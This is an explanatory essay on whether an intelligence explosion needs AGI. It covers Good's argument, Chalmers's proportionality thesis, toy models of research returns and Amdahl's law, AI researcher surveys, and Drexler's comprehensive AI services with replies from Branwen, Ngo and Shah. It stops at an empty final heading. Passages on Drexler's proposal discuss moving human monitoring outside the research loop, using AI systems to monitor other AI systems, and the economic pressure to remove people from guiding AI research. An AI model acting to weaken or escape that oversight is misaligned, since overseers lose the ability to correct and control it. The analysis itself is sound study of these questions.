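# Does an intelligence explosion require artificial general intelligence, or does it depend on how AI is designed and deployed?

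## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the research that produces better AI. Each system helps build a more capable successor, which gives more help with the next one, and the gaps between improvements shrink. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, when no machine could do AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) see signs over the past year that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so the question of what could set off an intelligence explosion now matters in practice.

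Researchers give three main answers. The first is that an intelligence explosion cannot start until a machine has human-like general intelligence. The second is that AI that is only good at research could start one earlier, and whether it does depends on how far people automate AI research and how much computing power they give it. The third is that neither kind of AI would lead to an explosion, because improvements become harder to find or some other input runs short.

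### Explosion and singularity

The technological singularity is the wider idea that technological progress accelerates beyond human prediction or control, and the intelligence explosion is its best-known version. Writers have meant quite different things by "singularity". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several definitions, including two that don't require anything to become infinite. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993) meant the point at which our old models of the world stop working, and the economist William Nordhaus (2021) meant the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

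In mathematics, though, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity within a finite time, and this stricter meaning also appears in the AI debate. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) used "intelligence explosion" for intelligence that rises rapidly to far beyond the human level, and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time. He distinguished both from a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computing resources, which could make existing minds run faster without making them more intelligent.

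Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the strict case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. So two people who define the term differently can disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible while expecting much the same future. Hutter thought the laws of physics would probably rule out a strict singularity, but he also thought that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the world could change enormously before computers reach them.

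### Recursive self-improvement

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes one of its later inputs. AI research contains such a loop as soon as one model helps to build the next, and the usual name for it is recursive self-improvement. Beyond that, usage splits. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the ways in which prominent people use the term:

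- Any feedback: the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply it wherever a model's capabilities contribute to improving models.
- Full autonomy: Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.
- Accelerating growth: the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make capabilities grow faster than exponentially.

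A coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour a day meets only the first description. A fully autonomous AI laboratory would not meet the third if each improvement took so much more effort than the last that progress slowed. Progress might also accelerate while people still directed the research, if the AI's share of the useful work grew fast enough.

Even one author may need more than one sense of "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham quotes Clark separating a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead uses the term broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and from explosive growth to gains that quickly fizzle out. Readers can therefore learn very little from an announcement that recursive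 self-improvement has begun unless the speaker says which kind.

### What "AGI" runs together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system about as capable as a person across nearly all intellectual tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts. Neither use fixed its meaning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes many definitions, including the one in OpenAI's mission statement: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

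That phrase covers three properties. "Most economically valuable work" refers to breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. "Outperform humans" refers to level, how well it does them. "Highly autonomous" refers to how much it can do without a person directing it.

An AI system's breadth and level can vary independently. "Levels of AGI", a framework that Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades level against skilled adults: a competent system performs at the 50th percentile, an expert one at the 90th, a virtuoso one at the 99th, and a superhuman one above everybody. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, the program that defeated champions at the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it plays Go extremely well but does nothing else. The DeepMind framework classifies breadth only as narrow or general. *Defining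 AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that they propose five levels of it, the highest covering all human cognitive tasks. The objection matters here because a system that can run an AI laboratory but cannot do a lawyer's job fits neither category well.

Autonomy also varies independently. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but only answers when prompted has broad abilities and little autonomy. Software that trades shares all night unattended is autonomous, even though its abilities are very narrow.

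The first two positions disagree mostly about the range of abilities a machine needs to start an intelligence explosion. People on both sides can accept that it must be good at AI research before it can speed that research up much. They disagree about whether that takes the full range of human abilities or only a particular set, such as writing code, designing experiments and judging which idea to try next.

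People disagree about whether the best AI systems of late 2026 already count as AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him and points out that he specified no definition or test. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and judged it "almost" AGI, since it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. His definition is lenient because it leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

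More test results may not settle whether current systems are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considers, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, the profile of human mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much human labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the particular verdicts deserve some caution, but the variation between definitions is hard to dismiss. If current systems do count as AGI, the condition set by the first position is already met, and that position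 no longer gives any reason to think a runaway is far off.

### Conditions and choices

A necessary condition is one without which something cannot happen, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough on its own to make it happen. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. Whether an intelligence explosion requires AGI is a question about necessity, so a single explosion started by a narrower system would show that AGI is not required.

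Good claimed in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine able to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. This means that such a machine would be sufficient for an explosion. Even if that is true, a lesser machine might also be enough, and even if it is false, AGI might still be necessary. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that such a machine would be sufficient. They argue that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes.

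The question's two answers could both be right. AGI might be necessary for an intelligence explosion but not sufficient, in which case the outcome would also depend on what people did with AGI.

People make two relevant choices. The first is whether to feed AI's output back into AI research. A company may own a system that can do the research and still have humans do it. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, and add that slow adoption or regulation could still leave humans doing it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists ways to deliberately restrain this feedback loop, including monthly limits on how fast capabilities can grow, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on certain approaches. Hutter, following the philosopher David Chalmers, thought "disinclination" was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity,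 though he did not think it very likely.

The second choice is how much staff and computing power to give the research, including computing power both for testing ideas and for running the AI researchers. A company could fully automate its research but give it few chips, or spend heavily on research done by humans.

### Returns to research

The strength of the loop depends heavily on the returns to research, written r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input (all research effort to date). Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or between nine and ten doublings, measured by the computing power needed to train a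 model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that if doubling the number of researchers also doubles software efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the returns are 2. They also say that experts disagree in large part because work on the real value has so far relied on flawed data and models.

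A toy calculation shows why the value 1 matters. Suppose that AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 6 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

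| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12 and 24 months | about 510 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 6, 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 6, 4.2 and 3 months | just under 20 months |

At r = 0.5, the research gets harder faster than the AI gets better at it, so progress fades even with no humans involved. At r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. At r = 2, there is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last and even an infinite number of doublings would fit within about 20 months.

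The two choices affect different parts of this calculation. If r is 2 but humans do all the research at a constant pace, better software doesn't speed up the research, and successive doublings take longer, at 6, 8.5 and 12 months. The decision to close the loop can therefore change whether doublings get shorter or longer. If research speed rises in proportion to computing power, a single twofold increase in computing power halves every time in the table, but doublings that were getting longer still get longer.

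Doubling times can keep shrinking without adding up to a finite total. If they were 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, each being 6 divided by its place in the series, growth would be faster than any exponential, but the total time would still increase without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this neglected class of growth between exponential growth and a singularity, and argues that a true singularity also needs the time for each cycle of the loop to fall rapidly towards zero.

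Real processes meet limits well before efficiency becomes infinite. The toy model holds r constant and assumes that research needs only AI labour, so it is never slowed by a shortage of chips or data. At r = 2, the model's tenth doubling takes about eight days and its twentieth about six hours, which is impossible if training and testing a new model takes weeks. But a process that stalled after the tenth doubling would still have made the software a thousand times more efficient in less than two years.

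## Good's 1965 argument and the claim that general intelligence must come first

People who think that a runaway has to wait for general intelligence usually start from Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in three sentences of an article that later writers often date to 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
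2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would be certain to follow and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

### What the argument uses

The third step relies only on the machine's ability to design machines. A machine that did this far better than anyone alive but couldn't follow a joke, settle a quarrel or plan a holiday wouldn't be ultraintelligent by Good's definition, yet it could still design better machines. General intelligence guarantees the ability Good needed, because a machine that beats people at everything must also beat them at design.

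General intelligence is necessary for an intelligence explosion, and not just sufficient, only if no machine could become good enough at designing machines without also becoming good at nearly everything else. Good's three sentences don't include that premise.

The fourth step also has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine gives us one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, each better at design than the last, with improvements that don't shrink.

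Good had made the argument twice before, from different starting points. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) asked only for a machine "good enough" to be put to work designing a better one, and suggested a price of $100 million. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, which is a much weaker claim than growth without limit.

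The 1962 route includes something like general intelligence, since Good expected people to get a machine designer by raising an artificial Newton. He thought this route was likely, but he didn't argue that it was the only one.

His 1959 lecture comes closer to a reason for necessity. Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so that the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. If that were right, nothing short of the critical size could help much with research. It hasn't turned out that way. People already use AI for a great deal of work while they argue about whether any existing system counts as AGI, and this is the long transition that Good thought unlikely. (He did hope that work on ordinary computers would lengthen it, to give people time to adapt.)

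### Loosemore and Goertzel's prerequisite

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding describes a common belief that AGI would set off an explosion because machines would take over the design of smarter machines, and human slowness would no longer hold the work back. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel go further in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, where they call an AGI smart enough to understand its own design the "one absolute prerequisite" for an explosion.

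Loosemore and Goertzel give two reasons for thinking that general intelligence must come first. First, they define AGI as having every form of intelligence that people have. Some people would understand how the AGI works, so the AGI could understand it too. Second, they argue that until such a machine exists, the depth and speed of human thought remain the bottleneck in the research, and the result is "just growth as usual".

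They also admit that generality alone wouldn't be enough. A machine might be bright enough to run a household and still be useless in an AI laboratory, as many people would be. The AGI that starts their explosion has to compete with the best human minds and think imaginatively about the design of intelligent systems. Their condition therefore requires both breadth and research skill, and the household example shows that research skill makes the difference. They don't consider what would happen if a system had the research skill without the breadth.

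Part of their claim is also true by definition. Loosemore and Goertzel date the start of the explosion from the moment when a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work" at a laboratory, and they count everything earlier as build-up. If narrower systems had already made AI research 50 times faster by then, the explosion still wouldn't have begun by their definition. They acknowledge that other people may use the term differently. Their definition also doesn't require much speed. They would still call a climb to 1,000 times human intelligence that took a whole century "an explosion of sorts".

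In a commentary published with the article in 2012, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned the prerequisite that an AGI understand its own design. He argued that people would have built the first AGI without understanding the design of their own minds, so an AGI might likewise build a better machine without understanding itself. He thought this especially plausible if the AGI were a neural network, a system that learns from examples and has no written program that explains its judgements. Bishop also noted that Loosemore and Goertzel seemed to assume a single machine, although a team of AGIs could do the work, as teams of people do now.

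Bishop's first point looks stronger now than it did in 2012, because the leading AI systems are neural networks. Developers can improve these networks by changing the data, the training method or the amount of computing power, even if they poorly understand how the networks work internally. An AI could presumably improve its successor in the same way. It would need to understand how to train a network, which is much less demanding than understanding its own mind.

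Loosemore and Goertzel weaken their own prerequisite when they answer a different objection, that AGI software might be too complicated for even an AGI to improve. They reply that the AGI could develop faster hardware instead, and that a thousandfold increase in speed would still count as an explosion. But a machine that designs faster chips needs to understand chips and has no obvious need to understand its own thinking.

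None of this shows that an explosion could start without AGI, and Bishop didn't claim that it could. He took AGI for granted and doubted the speed of what would follow. He wrote that the only known case of one intelligent species creating another kind of intelligence would have taken about 50,000 years.

### Skill at design as the condition

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument to show exactly what an opponent has to deny. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

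The last of these steps depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fills the gap in Good's fourth step, and Chalmers considered it the most promising place to attack the argument. He imagined that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might bring only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The philosopher David Thorstad later argued that Chalmers hadn't given enough support for the kind of growth the argument requires.

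On whether general intelligence is necessary, Chalmers is closer to the second position. He said that the path to AI++ "need not start at the human level". A system far less intelligent than a person could start it if it could improve itself or design better systems, and the machines would pass through the human level along the way. He wasn't confident that such a system would ever exist. Humanity was the clearest case he knew of something able to amplify intelligence, and his example of a lesser system was the "Gödel machine", a design for self-improving software that nobody had put into practice.

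He then restated the argument without using the idea of intelligence. There must be an ability, which he called G, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with still more G. People must be able to build a system with more G than they have themselves. And there must be another ability, H, that we care about and that rises when G rises. If all three conditions hold, both G and H explode.

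Chalmers suggested programming ability as a candidate for G and some specific kind of reasoning as H. In this version, an explosion can begin in one skill, and broad ability may follow as a result, depending on how closely other abilities are tied to G. Chalmers thought the ability to do science might more plausibly rise with G than the ability to be happy.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set a similar condition in their 2012 essay on the intelligence explosion. In a passage that Vinding quotes, they describe what happens once programmers have built an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". That phrase does not require the AI to be better than people at law, nursing or conversation.

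Even this condition may be stricter than necessary. An AI that is worse than the best researchers could still speed up research if it were cheap and ran in thousands of copies, or if it did the routine work and freed researchers to do the rest. In that case, though, people would still do part of the research.

### The tasks left to people

Loosemore and Goertzel's remark about the slowest step contains a better argument for the necessity of general intelligence than the one they made. Besides coding and calculation, AI research requires somebody to choose which problem to work on, decide whether a surprising result is real and work out what to do when a plan fails. If people still have to do those things, they limit how fast the research can go.

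Suppose that a project takes 100 days and each task has to wait for the one before. AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 10 days remain, so the project is at most 10 times faster. If AI does 99 days' worth instantly, the limit is 100 times. Engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. When AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people do, the overall speed-up is

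1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Real machines take some time, so the gain is smaller. An AI that does 90 per cent of the work 10 times as fast as people makes the project only 5.3 times as fast.

The last few tasks left to humans may also be the ones that require general intelligence. A specialised system can learn routine work because it varies little between projects, but surprises are harder to prepare for. A training run might fail because of a programming error, a faulty chip, mislabelled data or a mistaken theory, and whoever investigates has to consider all of these and perhaps a cause nobody has seen before. Choosing what to work on requires judging what will matter in two years. If only a machine with nearly the full range of human abilities could do such things, then only AGI could remove the last human step, and without it human work would always limit the speed-up.

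We can use the earlier toy model, with returns to research of 2, to see how much the ceiling matters. In this version, people work at a constant pace and always have to do a fixed share of the research. AI does the rest, starting at human speed and getting faster in proportion to its software. The two kinds of work happen one after the other, and the first doubling takes 6 months in every case.

| Share of research left to people | Shortest doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
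|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 months (the first) | about 37 years |
| 10 per cent | 3.6 months (the fourth) | a little over 5 years |
| 1 per cent | 1.2 months (the eighth) | 2 years |
| None | no shortest: each is shorter than the last | just under 20 months |

The argument that an intelligence explosion requires AGI holds up well here if "explosion" strictly means that efficiency goes to infinity in finite time. If people still do even 1 per cent of the research, doubling times shorten for a while and then lengthen again, and efficiency never reaches infinity in finite time. Only full automation produces an explosion in this sense, so the explosion requires AGI if full automation does.

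Most of the acceleration in this model comes before the last human task is automated. Reducing the human share of the work from 100 per cent to 10 per cent saves more than 30 years on the way to software a thousand times more efficient, while going from 1 per cent to none saves only about four months. The practical effects would therefore be large even if the mathematical definition were never met. The model is generous, but the conclusion about the last few tasks doesn't depend on its exact figures.

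The human share of the work is also not fixed. A laboratory could hire more people for the tasks that machines can't do, but they would need rare skills. It could let AI try ten approaches at once so that nobody has to pick one in advance, but this would waste computing power on bad ideas. It could have people check only a sample of the results, but this would let mistakes through. The human share could also grow, because faster machines produce more results for people to judge.

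It is also far from clear that the last tasks need general intelligence rather than good judgement about AI research. Someone who is excellent at choosing machine-learning experiments may be very bad at contract law, which doesn't matter for their work in a laboratory. Loosemore and Goertzel's household machine had broad abilities but no research skill, and the reverse is just as easy to imagine. Many mental abilities do tend to go together in people, but Chalmers warned that they might not in artificial systems. In 2019, Eric Drexler rejected the claim that AGI must come first, and expected specialised services to cover the research together.

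The case for necessity therefore depends on whether anyone can build research judgement without also building most other human abilities, which is a factual question that reasoning about definitions can't answer. If that's impossible, the strict explosion requires AGI, but the large, finite acceleration that would come first still doesn't.

The same arithmetic counts against Loosemore and Goertzel's confidence that AGI would be enough. In reply to the worry that experiments are slow, they argue that laboratories today are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if research were also at the limit of how fast anyone can run experiments. This is a fair reason to think experiments aren't the main limit now. But once AI makes scientists plentiful, the next slowest step sets the pace, and that step may well be the experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel partly allow for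 this, saying that a clever enough experimenter might find quicker ways to get the same information, and that nobody can know in advance how far this would go.

### What surveys of AI researchers can tell us

If an intelligence explosion requires AGI, a forecast of when AGI will arrive is also a forecast of the earliest date for an explosion. The largest source of such forecasts is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the questions from the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so the answers can be compared over time.

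The surveys cover "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. In the 2023 round, the median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the 2022 round, the date was 2060.

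The 2047 date is a poor guide to when AI could take over AI research. It refers to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a far higher bar than doing AI research well. It is also a higher bar than Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI, which only has to compete with the best people. Anyone who treats 2047 as the earliest date for an explosion is already assuming that general intelligence must come first, and is using an unusually demanding definition of it.

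The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2047 when the question was about machines that could do every task more cheaply than people, but 2116 when it was about the full automation of every occupation, even though a machine that could do every task would seem able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people who answer such surveys may be more optimistic about AI than their colleagues, and that nobody has a track record in predicting AGI. Individual guesses have also been wrong. In 1962 Good predicted his machine for 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more likely than not that it would be built in the twentieth century.

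*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on long interviews with researchers at leading AI companies and others who had published on recursive improvement. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. General intelligence isn't part of this definition, which is also weaker than the strict one. The researchers disagreed about whether such an explosion is possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be. The interviewers chose them for the variety of their views, so their answers can't show how common each view is among AI researchers.

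The title of a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise names the automation of AI research as the possible trigger. Good's trigger was a machine that surpasses people at everything. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

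## Drexler's 2019 proposal: AI research automated by specialised services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a laboratory where progress keeps getting faster without the single AGI that Loosemore and Goertzel imagined taking over the research. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought most people who discussed an intelligence explosion wrongly assumed that it required a self-improving agent, and that this assumption made them complacent about how soon rapid progress could come.

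Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to what he called an AGI agent, a single system with a full range of abilities that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself. A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document and searching for a better neural network design.

### Automating the research one task at a time

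Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so machines would eventually be able to do all AI research.

Anyone who doubts that a machine could learn to choose a good research problem will reject the assumption. But the argument doesn't require a single machine to take over every task, and in this Drexler differs from Loosemore and Goertzel.

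Different machines can do the tasks in AI research because the tasks are loosely coupled, meaning that each can be done with little knowledge of how the others work. Drexler's examples, none of which requires a system that is good at everything, are developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), searching for better network designs and designing chips.

Drexler could already point to programs from 2017 that tuned the settings of a training run or found better network designs. People still had to define the range of possibilities that each program searched, and he expected both this work and the most fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. He thought the narrow automation mattered anyway, because it lets researchers test their ideas sooner, and some of those ideas will be tools that automate further tasks. Each round of improvement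 would therefore get faster long before anyone automated the whole process.

No system in this process has to change itself. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by its competence, or what it could already do. Drexler points out that we also call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and that learning and competence can exist separately. An expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that no longer learns. When they want a better one, they build a new version, and the tools they build it with can stay the same. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent writing, lists the related insight that recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than recursive *self*-improvement.

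Drexler wrote that such a process could reach a pace with "no obvious limits", but his argument doesn't support a claim that strong. He explains what could close the feedback loop, but not how strong it would be. If the returns to research were 0.5, progress would still slow down in a laboratory where software did everything.

### One development cycle

Suppose a laboratory wants a service that finds mislabelled examples in its training data. In Drexler's picture, the work would go roughly like this:

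1. One service interprets the request, asks which kinds of mistake matter most and suggests some possible designs. People choose between them.
2. A building service assembles a candidate from a stock of trainable parts, training methods and earlier products. It trains the candidate on suitable data and scores it by how many known errors it catches.
3. Other services, which the laboratory developed separately, criticise the design and try to make the candidate fail.
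4. The laboratory puts a stable version to work.
5. Monitoring services collect the mistakes that each copy makes, together with complaints from users, and the developers train the next version on this pooled experience.

The laboratory then uses the new service to clean the data for its other systems, including the next service for building AI. This creates a feedback loop, because the service that builds AI is itself a product of the same kind of work. The laboratory as a whole has become better at making AI, although no single part has improved itself.

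People could do any of these steps. Drexler expected people to move gradually from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. He thought the steps would stay much the same as machines took them over, because any research and development has to turn general principles into products that suit a particular purpose.

### Fast research and slower applications

Human involvement might slow the work down. Drexler addressed this concern by separating basic research from applications. Basic research produces better algorithms, training methods and tools, and need not directly affect the outside world. Applications, such as a system that advises patients, do affect it directly and need a lot of human direction. Drexler didn't think this direction would slow development, because finding out what people want is part of making something useful.

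Drexler also distinguished three roles for people in basic research: participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate carry out a step of the work themselves, so everything else may have to wait for them. Guidance means setting goals and judging results, and monitoring means watching the systems and stepping in if something looks dangerous. He argued that guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the research loop, so neither has to slow the research down.

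Suppose each research cycle takes nine days of machine work, plus one day for a person to approve the result. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the machine work can make the research at most ten times faster. If people instead review the work every 30 days while it continues, the reviews don't limit its speed, but each review has to cover more changes as the cycles get shorter. A reviewer would check about three rounds of changes with nine-day cycles and 720 with one-hour cycles.

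The separation keeps the research fast but gives people less control over each improvement. Drexler thought AI could help with the monitoring. That might well work, though people would then rely on one set of AI systems to monitor another.

Human guidance is harder to move outside the research loop. People could set the laboratory's goals each month without delaying the work, but researchers also have to decide in every cycle which idea to try next, given the latest result. Drexler suggested using human judgements as training signals for the components that do the research or allocate its resources. Those components would then need good research judgement of their own. Both his proposal and the argument that AGI must come first therefore depend on whether a machine can have such judgement without most other human abilities.

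### General agents as products of the research

Drexler calls general self-modifying agents potential "products—not components" of AI development. He means that an advanced laboratory could make such an agent but wouldn't need one to become advanced.

Drexler argues in part that before a machine could turn itself into a superintelligence, it would have to be very good at developing AI. Its makers would have had earlier, weaker versions and would know how to use them. It would be natural to use these for ordinary research straight away, so the research would speed up before any general agent existed.

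A single machine that did AI research would be harder to build than a set of separate tools, because it would need the same ways to design networks, test them and correct its mistakes, and would also have to combine them in one system that runs itself.

Drexler also thought there would be little practical reason to build a general agent. People want particular things from AI, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and no single service requires every ability. If a laboratory can develop whatever service a customer asks for, a general agent adds little. He still expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to, and he admitted that advanced services would make it easier.

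If he is right, AGI in the sense of a single general agent arrives late, and an intelligence explosion could come first.

### Whether agents would replace tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* against Holden Karnofsky's idea that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent would find the route and then drive the car. Branwen thinks agents will be more economically competitive and more intelligent than tools.

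The economic argument applies Amdahl's law to human approval. If people have to approve every action, the delay they cause matters more as everything else speeds up. People can also begin to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first improved the results by choosing between the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

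A system learns more from some data than from others, and some questions are worth more computing power than others. A system that can choose its data, its experiments and how it uses computing power will therefore learn faster than one that can't. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

Branwen's argument about intelligence does little to weaken Drexler's proposal, because Drexler's services don't have to be tools in Karnofsky's sense. They can include agents, as long as each has a limited task and limited resources. For example, a service that chooses experiments and runs them within a fixed budget is an agent by Branwen's standard, and Drexler's proposal allows it. Branwen gives good reasons to make research services more autonomous, but doesn't give any for merging them all into one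 machine.

The economic argument is more of a threat because it applies to the people who guide the work. Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions. He argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave more time, and that people can compare the options AI systems suggest, so they have little reason to give up control. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, disagreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He pointed out that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice. The company might then join its systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

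There is probably real pressure to remove people from AI research, but it affects who controls the research more than what kind of machine does it. Removing people would speed up the research without making any single machine general.

### Whether one integrated system would do better

Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that services would stay ahead. He thought it was hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a single agent.

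Many tasks don't divide neatly between services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. It's hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. People also use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

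Another problem is that someone or something must combine the services for an unfamiliar task. An overseer that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. It would begin to resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Ngo objected to parts whose jobs and connections people have to specify, not to separate parts as such. His reason was that networks that learn their own internal organisation had usually done better than networks that people designed piece by piece.

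Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, later turned this into a prediction about timing. He thought that an integrated system will beat a structured collection at any given task if there is enough data, computing power and model capacity, but that the collection wins with less of them. Because harder tasks need more of all three, he expected collections to do the hardest tasks of the day and integrated systems to take those tasks over later. By then, people would be assembling collections for even harder tasks.

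Drexler replied to Shah that broad ability consists of many skills with few direct links between them, such as knowing ancient Greek and knowing particle physics. He added that whatever connects the skills inside one system could presumably connect separate services too. His point about few links seems weaker for AI research than for knowledge in general, because the best training algorithm depends partly on the chips that will run it, and a useful benchmark depends on what the latest models can do.

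If Shah is right, neither form is required for faster research. Which one carries out the research at a given time depends on how hard the research is and how much data and computing power developers have.

### Whether the collection would already be general

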